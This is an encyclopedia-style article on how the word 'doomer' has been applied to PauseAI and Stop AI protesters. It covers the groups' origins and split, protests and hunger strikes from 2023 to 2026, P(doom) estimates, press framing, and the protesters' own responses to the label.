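# The "doomer" label for PauseAI and Stop AI protesters

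## The two protest groups and the word "doomer"

"Doomer" is an informal and usually disparaging word for a person who expects catastrophe. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it means someone who thinks AI may well kill or disempower humanity. Some journalists, critics and supporters of faster AI development have used it for the members of PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that demonstrate outside AI companies to oppose building more powerful systems. The same people also use it for researchers, writers and donors who fear AI.

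### How the groups began and why they split

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. In May Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had first become worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, because of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. PauseAI held its first public action that same month, a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

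The letter inspired the group's main demand, which Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes as a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI wants an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train general AI only if they could guarantee its safety, and could release a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The pause could therefore last a long time. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist who leads PauseAI in the United States, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that she wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and "frontier" refers to the most capable general models at a given time. People can support this demand and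 still hope that someone builds AGI one day.

Stop AI's founders do not want AGI built at all. Sam Kirchner, who then ran a small group called No AGI, told VentureBeat on the same occasion that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". Besides the risk of extinction, he argued that people would lose the meaning they find in their work if AGI did everything for everyone. Later that year he and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI. A press release from Stop AI (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. The group calls on the government to ban AGI permanently, and at one protest it also demanded that OpenAI shut down.

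Stop AI's public estimates of the danger have been extreme. When it announced a blockade of OpenAI for October 2024, it put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 percent, arguing that nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that such a system would stay safe. The lack of a proof of safety does not make disaster nearly certain, and an organizer who defended the figure conceded that the announcement had skipped steps in the reasoning. He argued more fully that machines that maintain and reproduce themselves need conditions that are lethal to people, and that no control system could hold them back forever. One critic replied that failures in automated factories do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them.

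The two groups differed in practice over civil disobedience, the deliberate, non-violent breaking of the law as protest. Kirchner and Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI, and both wanted to block company doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune (2026). According to UnHerd (2026), which interviewed Reichstadter, the two men met through PauseAI, found that they agreed on direct action and started a group that allowed it. Both accounts trace the split to civil disobedience, but they differ on whether the men were expelled or chose to leave. PauseAI's American branch says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded.

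The difference shows in how each group prepares a demonstration. Before a rally in Brussels in February 2026, PauseAI told participants that the event was "peaceful, lawful, and authorized" and asked them to read a code of conduct. Stop AI's plan for October 2024 was for members to sit in front of OpenAI's gate, go to jail, and return after their release to block it again. At trial they would plead necessity, admitting that they broke the law but arguing that doing so in an emergency prevented a greater harm. Climate activists have tried this defense with mixed results.

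Stop AI also quarreled with people who share its fears. Elmore and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, both come from AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that funds much of the field. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic. On social media, Stop AI has criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known writer to argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, would kill everyone. Stop AI's leadership also broke up in 2025, when Reichstadter left in August after internal disputes and Kirchner disappeared later in the year.

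### The protests from 2023 to 2026

Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, were the only protesters at PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. That November, members stood outside the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI and Kirchner's No AGI held a joint protest at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where dozens of people asked employees leaving work to quit their jobs. The protesters were concerned about extinction, but they also wanted OpenAI to drop the Pentagon as a client. The company had just deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy.

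PauseAI's next large effort came on 13 May 2024, a week before a second summit in Seoul, with protests in thirteen countries. In London, only about 20 people gathered outside a government department, according to both *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) and a *Wired* report excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* Gordon interviewed a freelance writer who had lost work since the release of ChatGPT but said she had come mainly because she feared what later models might do. A student who gave a speech complained about how AI companies treat their workers and take other people's writing.

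Stop AI announced its sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024. In February 2025 it returned to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three people for trespassing, including Reichstadter. According to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, the group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest. Stop AI titled its announcement of another protest there in July "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" Hunger strikes outside AI companies followed in September.

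Protest crowds grew in 2026. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in London on 28 February. In March, nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of OpenAI and Musk's xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). The march was called "Stop the AI Race" and included PauseAI members, academics and former employees of AI laboratories. A second march with the same name went from OpenAI to Anthropic on 11 July.

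The San Francisco marchers asked for less than either group does. They wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if all the other major companies credibly did the same, so no company would have to pause alone. Sloan (2026) explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined in July because the demand was so precise, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Turnout at such events is therefore a poor guide to how many people hold PauseAI's views, let alone Stop AI's.

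In September 2026 the protesters' central claim reached a much larger audience. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had publicly acknowledged a chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street the following week. By then, according to Foot, tens of thousands of people had signed up to its British campaign. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered an October rally outside OpenAI, part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI development.

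The largest and least certain attendance figure is around 1,000, for a PauseAI rally on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports the figure and says PauseAI called the rally its largest so far, but doesn't say where it was held or who counted, so the number is best treated as rough. Hundreds more marched through London on 5 December, but the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and the campaign Pull The Plug organized that march, and data centers' electricity use was one of its main themes.

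### From peak oil to AI

"Doomer" is older than either group. In the mid-2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts its final decline, used it for those who expected society to collapse afterwards. Some were resigned, while others stocked up, changed their diets or refitted their homes. One doomer, a US Army Ranger, advised the others to keep a positive attitude. At this stage the word referred to what a person predicted, and many doomers used it for themselves.

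The word "doomer" became associated with despair in 2018, when users of the message board 4chan drew "the Doomer", a cartoon man in his twenties who wore dark clothes, smoked and had given up on life. The name played on "boomer". A year later Jonathan Franzen published an essay in *The New Yorker* arguing that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and discussion of the essay introduced the word to a general audience. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked this kind of writing, arguing that it leads to inaction just as surely as denial does. In arguments about the climate, calling someone a doomer often means accusing them of giving up.

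The word spread from there to other feared disasters, including runaway AI, where those who use it are mostly critical of the fear. It can still suggest despair, so a reader who knows it from climate politics may assume that an "AI doomer" has given up. That assumption doesn't fit someone who spends a Saturday marching to Anthropic.

### P(doom)

People who work on AI risk also use the word "doom." P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term probably dates from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in careful reasoning, and became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has given an estimate of less than 0.01 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25 percent, and Yudkowsky more than 95 percent. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely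 AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was 14.4 percent because a minority gave much higher estimates than the rest.

These figures are hard to compare because people answer different questions. Some count only extinction. Paul Christiano, a former research head at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, but the chance of extinction at about 20 percent. Others give a conditional probability. Someone might see a 40 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. Their estimate of the overall risk from superintelligence would be 20 percent (0.4 × 0.5), but they could truthfully answer "50 percent" if asked what superintelligence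 would bring.

Forecasts also depend on how people respond to the danger. Miller told Foot that a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade was "somewhat optimistic" if development continued, but that he did not expect extinction because he thought people would see the danger and stop. He can sound like a pessimist or an optimist depending on which part is quoted. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her P(doom), then gave a figure of 15 percent. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* recounts the exchange and also describes the writer Isaac King's objection that stating a high number is partly a way to show which social group one belongs to.

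### Three meanings of "AI doomer"

AISafety.info is a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk. Its entry *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get a person called a doomer.

In its mildest sense, "doomer" means someone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts hold this view, as do the heads of some leading AI companies. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the statement, so this sense of the word includes him, even though the protesters have blockaded his company's offices.

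In a stronger sense, a doomer is someone who thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The usual examples are Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Their view is a minority one among AI researchers, at least half of whom gave a probability of 5 percent or less in the 2023 survey.

The remaining view is fatalism, the belief that extinction is coming and there is no point in resisting it. This is close to what "doomer" suggests in arguments about the climate. According to AISafety.info, however, fatalism is uncommon among people worried about AI, and many so-called AI doomers are optimistic about technology in general but not about AI.

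Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed replacing the label with names based on a person's estimate of the risk. People who put it below 2 percent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2 to 20 percent "AGI-wary", those from about 20 to 80 percent "AGI-alarmed", and those above that "AGI-grim". None of these names has caught on. Bensinger also suggested separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI, since a person's estimate of the risk does not determine what they want done about it. Amodei, who puts the risk at 10 to 25 percent, runs a company that builds frontier AI, and someone protesting against that company may give the same estimate.

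## Who called the protesters doomers, and why

Direct uses of "doomer" for the people demonstrating outside AI companies are hard to find. The clearest is a September 2025 headline about a man on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Investors, executives and academics have also used the word, but mostly for donors, researchers or everyone who fears AI.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In April 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to negotiate an international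 halt. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would fast until Amodei agreed to one.

A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a fast with Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduced the statement in which Trazzi said he had come "because we are in an emergency". He asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, a request similar to the one the San Francisco marchers would make in 2026.

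Trazzi stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days, and according to UnHerd the companies never responded. Trazzi still thought the London strike had been worthwhile. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post introducing his 22-minute documentary about the strike, he mentions support from DeepMind employees and lists the outlets that covered the protest, including The Verge, Sky News and the Telegraph.

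### How news outlets described the strikers

*Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) quotes an unflattering Telegraph headline, "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". When Reichstadter was in his fourth week without food, Decrypt, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, went further with the headline "AI Doomer Still Starving During Week Four of Anthropic Hunger Strike". It calls him by the label instead of his name, and "still starving" makes him sound faintly ridiculous.

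The San Francisco Standard called the same people hunger strikers, activists and protesters. Its first sentence mentioned their "deep concerns about the threat artificial intelligence could pose to human existence", but it did not label them by that fear, as Decrypt and the Telegraph did.

Matthew Field's report for the Telegraph was fair despite its mocking headline. In the passage that Murrell quotes, Field wrote that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed the 2023 extinction statement along with Altman, and that AI leaders were still putting hundreds of billions into new models. This showed readers that the strikers shared their fear with the people they were protesting against. The Standard's headline was politer, but it described the strikers as "calling for an end to AI", which overstates Trazzi's conditional demand.

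The word "prophets" also had some basis in how Reichstadter talked. During a video call with Sheremet, which a Standard reporter watched, he told the story of Sodom, the city God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

In its reports on the San Francisco marches of March and July 2026, Decrypt switched from "doomers" to protesters and activists, though three articles are too few to establish a trend. A crowd that included academics and former laboratory employees may have been harder to mock than one man in a folding chair, or a different editor may have written the headlines.

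Another hunger strike outside Anthropic, in November 2026, allows a closer comparison with 2025. Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on 23 November. He wanted the company to stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His other demands included that Anthropic spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). He listed eight conditions and promised to end the strike if the company met any one of them.

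Davis's headline for Gizmodo named the strike and its cause without labeling Callender. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) called him an "activist", although one of his demands was a warning that "AI might kill everyone". TechSpot had used the same word for Reichstadter and Trazzi the year before, in midian182's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, although that article was not entirely solemn and opened with "WTF?!" On the tenth day of Callender's fast, Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, referred to the "AI safety movement". The article's summary calls it "a movement about the apocalypse", which conveys much of what "doomer" does without using the word.

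Coverage of larger protests in the same months was similar. Around a hundred people stood in the rain outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. Digital Journal's *We don't want to die* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, took its title from the demonstrators' plea and called them "protesters". KQED had called those at the October rally at OpenAI "activists". These reports show that journalists could cover the protests without using "doomer", though they don't show that "protester" and "activist" are the usual terms across the press.

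Writers also belittled the protests in other ways. Politico called PauseAI a "rag-tag group" in 2023. The *Wired* report on the London protest of May 2024, in the excerpt on Slashdot, describes PauseAI neutrally as "a group of activists", but it opens with the protesters getting stuck in the middle of a chant. Asked when they wanted safe AI, one of them suggested "Later?" The harshest example is *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection after a march past OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Eastman put the word "protests" in quotation marks and described the marchers as "a small but vocal contingent". He disputes whether the protest is genuine at all, whereas calling someone a "doomer" at least accepts that they believe what they are saying.

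### Sacks, e/acc and the industry's allies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had made a similar accusation of fakery ten months earlier. In a post on X in November 2025, he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that he meant a network of wealthy effective altruists and the organizations they fund. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech industry culture. She had traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk from AI to a handful of donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and concluded that the hundreds of groups involved were a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents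 in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

The spending is large, but it does not show that donors created the distrust. Some of it paid for technical research, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and two countries can differ over AI for many reasons besides philanthropy. If donors did try to frighten Americans about extinction, they were not very successful. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's concerns are cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, likewise found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI.

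Roytburg describes the post as being about donors and the groups they fund, not protesters. Sacks had an even narrower target in an earlier post, from August 2025, quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", rejecting the forecast that one AI model would pull far ahead of all the others. He pointed out that five American companies were competing closely, but admitted that this could change.

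Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI faster and oppose efforts to slow them down, had been using "doomer" since at least 2023. Many belong to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. When OpenAI's board fired Altman that November, e/acc supporters blamed effective altruists. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen reposted a thread in which another founder told "Doomer people" that they had wasted their chance with a "ridiculous stunt". An e/acc account under the name Beff Jezos replied that nobody would trust "EAs and Doomers ever again". These posts were about the firing, so they don't show that e/acc supporters attacked PauseAI or Stop AI. A brief search found no e/acc remarks about the street protests, but it could have missed some because much of the movement's writing is scattered across social media.

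By 2026 the word had entered American election campaigns. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, were calling the AI safety community "doomers". The super PACs, whose backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump, accused it of holding back American progress and of promoting regulation that would help Anthropic, which had taken early investment from some of the same donors. The accusation about Anthropic fits the demonstrators badly, since they have marched on the company, fasted outside it and demanded that it stop.

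### After the attack on Altman's home

The label took on a more serious meaning in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Two days later they arrested two more people after a shot was fired near the house, though it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at Altman.

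Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers" for the firebomb, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accused the movement of inspiring political violence and described the attackers as its followers. The suspect's known link to the movement was weak. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. This suggests where he might have come across the idea, but not that any protest group encouraged him to act on it.

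Other journalists kept more distance from the label. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, attributed it to others, reporting that some people online were blaming "so-called 'AI doomers'". Her Fortune colleague Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, called the two organizations "anti-AI groups" that faced questions after the attack. Goldman's term avoids the ridicule of "doomer", but it fits PauseAI rather loosely, since the group asks only for a pause.

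Stop AI had already faced this kind of criticism over one of its founders. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* followed reports that a co-founder had abandoned nonviolence and assaulted another member, and that threats had led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. Even that headline uses "doomer" for the rhetoric that supposedly radicalized the man, whom it calls an "activist".

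### Critics of AI hype

People who distrust the AI industry also use the word, for almost the opposite reason to accelerationists, who think doomers are delaying a wonderful technology. These critics of AI hype think doomers believe too much of what AI companies say about their products. Two such critics are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had just hosted. Hanna was disappointed to see Sanders going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space".

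Bender and Hanna's main complaint was about responsibility. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that talk of a future machine takeover distracts from the people who build, sell and profit from AI now. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in passing. Bender objected to his comparison with nuclear treaties because governments made promises about their own conduct in those treaties, whereas an AI treaty would require governments to control private companies.

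The episode is about a senator and several researchers rather than protesters, but in one clip Sanders says that governments should have paused AI development while they worked out how to make it safe, which is very close to PauseAI's demand. Murrell criticizes the hunger strikers directly on similar grounds, but doesn't call them doomers. She suggests that biased systems, job losses and mass surveillance are perhaps "the real issues that should inspire protests against AI firms".

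The complaint about responsibility is weaker against the protesters than against a panel in Washington. Reichstadter sat outside a particular company and asked its chief executive to account for himself, so he was not excusing the people building AI. Maréchal's claim that an "overwhelming scientific consensus" rejects the danger is also overstated. AI researchers in the 2023 survey typically gave low estimates, but that is not a consensus that the risk is imaginary.

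### The case for using the word

Even as an insult, "doomer" is still useful because it is short and many readers already know it. In September 2026, Fortune used it without explanation in the headline *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), for an article about the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation. "People who think AI may cause human extinction" would not easily fit in a ten-word headline.

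"Doomer" is also more specific than the neutral terms. An "activist" could be someone who objects to a data center's electricity use or to chatbots in schools, while a "doomer" is someone worried about catastrophe. That is accurate for Stop AI, which put its slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" at the head of a press release in April 2025 as well as the one in July. In the July release, the group warned of "mass job loss and ultimately human extinction", but most of the text was about extinction, and it ended with a promise to protest against OpenAI "until our death". When FOX LA covered the group's protest in February 2025, it reported "human extinction" as the concern. A journalist who calls such a group doomers can fairly answer that the group raised the prospect of doom first.

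Some people who take the danger seriously also thought the protesters were inviting the label. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that blockading an AI company while talking about existential risk would not persuade passers-by and would "just make you look like a doomsayer caricature". The critic wrote that AI protesters, unlike climate protesters, could not point to a scientific consensus.

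This case is strongest for Stop AI and for individuals like Reichstadter, who said of the AI companies that "they're trying to kill you and your family". It is weaker for a whole crowd. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic and considered fasting too, told The San Francisco Standard that AI was "a horrible threat", but the dangers she then named were lost jobs, data privacy and environmental damage from data centers.

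## How the protesters answered

PauseAI's published answers mostly respond to related charges, such as the claim that its members fear technology or oppose AI altogether. Some of the group's allies have addressed "doomer" directly, and they disagree over whether to use it.

### "Techno-optimists"

PauseAI's *FAQ* answers the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?" by saying that most members consider themselves techno-optimists. According to the group, many love gadgets or work on AI, and they found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk because they had been excited about how it could help people. PauseAI cites no survey of its members, but in *Should we pause AI development* (2024), Meindertsma told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that many of the protesters were software or AI engineers and that the group was trying to attract other kinds of people.

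PauseAI also says that current models are not an existential threat and that the next ones probably won't be either. Its proposal would keep almost all existing AI legal. But it does not play down the danger from later systems, and compares humanity to passengers boarding a plane whose engineers see a 14 percent chance of a crash. The figure is the mean estimate in a survey of AI researchers. PauseAI acknowledges that the median was much lower, though few people would board a plane at those odds either. Members who call themselves techno-optimists therefore deny disliking technology but do not deny fearing a catastrophe.

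The same distinction came up in November 2025, after Transformer published its guide to the protest groups. Readers speaking for PauseAI objected in the comments to the label "anti-AI". One wrote that "we are anti-AGI, this is COMPLETELY different", and said that the label usually came from technology lobbyists and that the group was fighting it. On 28 November, Transformer added a note that it had updated the article to clarify that the groups "are not all opposed to all forms of AI". The note doesn't mention the complaints, so it is unclear whether they prompted the change.

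Protesters who shed the "anti-AI" label could still be called doomers, because "doomer" describes what someone expects from AI rather than whether they oppose it. A PauseAI member may expect a catastrophe while using a chatbot every day, and an illustrator who hates image generators may be anti-AI without expecting one.

PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, had been more relaxed about labels. He told Greenberg that he had invited a journalist to the 2023 Brussels demonstration by calling it probably "the first anti-AI protest in the world". Seven people took part, and he thought Politico's phrase "rag-tag group" described them fairly, since they were not professional protesters. In his experience journalists were mostly fair, though they kept an emotional distance from what he told them. The backlash came mainly from e/acc supporters on Twitter. He worried more that journalists would lose interest,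 because they had barely covered some of the later protests.

PauseAI has also answered the suspicion that it exaggerates. In the group's press release about its February 2026 London march, Miller said there was a scientific consensus that superintelligent systems "could have catastrophic consequences: this is not hyperbole". The word "could" makes this a fairly modest claim. The release also quotes Stuart Russell saying that, if companies build superintelligence, most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent. The 2023 survey of AI researchers does not establish that, since its median answer was lower, but respondents were not asked to assume that anyone would build superintelligence.

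### Accepting the word

Liron Shapira, a PauseAI supporter who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, calls himself a doomer. In a 2026 episode, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, he argued that the label is workable because ordinary people don't find the idea behind it crazy. He said that when he asks people with no technical background whether AI might go rogue and kill everybody, about three quarters of them nod along. Some of the passers-by he interviewed on camera around the launch of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said they thought it might.

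This is an informal impression of how people react to the prediction, not to the word "doomer". People might agree that AI could kill everyone and still think less of someone introduced to them as a doomer. Shapira concedes that those who agree may not worry about it. He is still willing to frighten people, and said in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* that "fearmongering gets a bad rap".

Shapira's outlook is less bleak than the "doomer" label suggests. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he gives a 50 percent chance that by 2050 humanity will have permanently lost nearly everything valuable about its future. He chose the figure partly to show how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01 percent, and he also considers 12 percent a sane estimate. He is optimistic about technology in the short term, has children and saves for retirement. He rejects the idea that a consistent doomer would turn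 to violence, arguing that murdering an AI executive would not change policy and that democracy is the way to win everyone's support.

Shapira's guest in the episode about Amodei, Harlan Stewart, works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was speaking for himself. He isn't fond of "doomer" and tries not to spread it, but he sympathizes with journalists who need a quick name for people with an unfamiliar view, and he thinks fighting the word is probably hopeless. According to Shapira, Yudkowsky hates the word and regards it as a weapon against people like him.

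Both men object much more strongly to one definition of the word. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei used "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, and called that belief self-fulfilling. Stewart replied that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would relax instead of working to prevent it. He puts the overall chance of disaster at about 75 percent, but at over 90 percent if someone builds superintelligence with current methods. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that nobody will. That possibility also explains why someone with a very high estimate might join a protest.

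Shapira was also offended that Amodei described doomers as quasi-religious. Some people do expect an apocalypse for religious reasons, he said, but Amodei had known the researchers at Stewart's institute for years and knew that their arguments were different. By not saying which doomers he meant, Amodei could dismiss the strongest arguments along with the weakest.

### The word as an identity

Some people in AI safety circles would rather nobody used "doomer", even in a friendly way. Their argument borrows from the essayist and investor Paul Graham, who thought that people argue badly about politics and religion because these become part of their identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence I've seen, I think a catastrophe is likely" is stating a belief that new evidence can change, while "I'm a doomer" sounds more like belonging to a team. People already tend to share the views of those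 around them, so the label makes it easy to divide them into camps that defend their own side.

Another objection to "doomer" is that outsiders seem to use the word more often than the people it describes, and most of us would think it hostile to impose a name on a group that hadn't chosen it. A further objection is that the word has several meanings, so a speaker and a listener may have different people in mind.

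Those who make this case concede that groups sometimes reclaim insults. Members of the rationalist community around LessWrong put up with being called "rats", and "doomer" could become less insulting in the same way. But it would still turn a belief into an identity. "AI pessimist" would be a more neutral short label, but a long description such as "people who think AI will probably kill us" might be better. Because it is awkward to repeat, it would encourage people to discuss the evidence instead of each other.

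Shapira is a partial counterexample. He says he could easily move his estimate by tens of percentage points, and it has been rising slowly, so the label has not stopped him from changing his opinion. But he has built a show around the word "doom", with a jingle for when he asks guests for their P(doom), so he would have more to lose than most people if he changed his mind completely.

### A broader coalition

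Other organizers have responded to the narrow image of their movement by bringing in people with different worries. Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier AI for whatever reason. Its supporters include artists worried about copyright, actors who want control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. Like most PauseAI leaders, Elmore worries most about extinction. She argues that the camps need not compete, because a pause would help with all their concerns.

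PauseAI tried this approach on a larger scale in London on 28 February 2026, when it marched with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on the harm AI already does. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They want citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. The march had a narrower demand, which PauseAI's event page addressed to the head of every AI company. It called on them to support a pause "in principle", provided all the others paused too and independent auditors checked that they did.

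The march went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's international organization, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organizing director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

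The marchers' concerns were just as varied. Many told Transformer about data centers and their water use. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work, and one of them had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction, although he doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account of the day, describes a conversation with a lawyer who had noticed the march. He used AI to draft documents and feared for his job because it sometimes wrote better than he did.

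Attendance figures differ widely. Transformer estimated 300 people at the march's peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands". *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), published in the *Spectator*, put the crowd at the opening rally at 100. About 300 is the most credible figure for the march, since Transformer's estimate is close to PauseAI's count and to a marcher's guess, which allowed for anything from 200 to 500. Evans may have counted before everyone arrived, but nothing supports "thousands".

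Despite the wider range of causes, observers still heard a message of doom. Evans reported that marchers enthusiastically took up the chant "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die", and he ended his column by joking that most of them "can't wait to die", although they had marched to ask companies not to kill them. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher who writes as sayyesdono complained of "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from the speakers. The marcher thought it was hype that had little to do with how most people encounter AI, a complaint Bender and Hanna also make.

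Another marcher, who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, had the opposite complaint. This person felt the day was a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, in which a few sensible remarks about extinction got lost. At the assembly, half of the people at the marcher's table were mainly worried about extinction. Members of another table reported that they could all agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The marcher still felt positive about PauseAI but was reluctant to join another march with partners like these. A coalition broad enough to shed the "doomer" label may therefore lose some of the people most worried about extinction.

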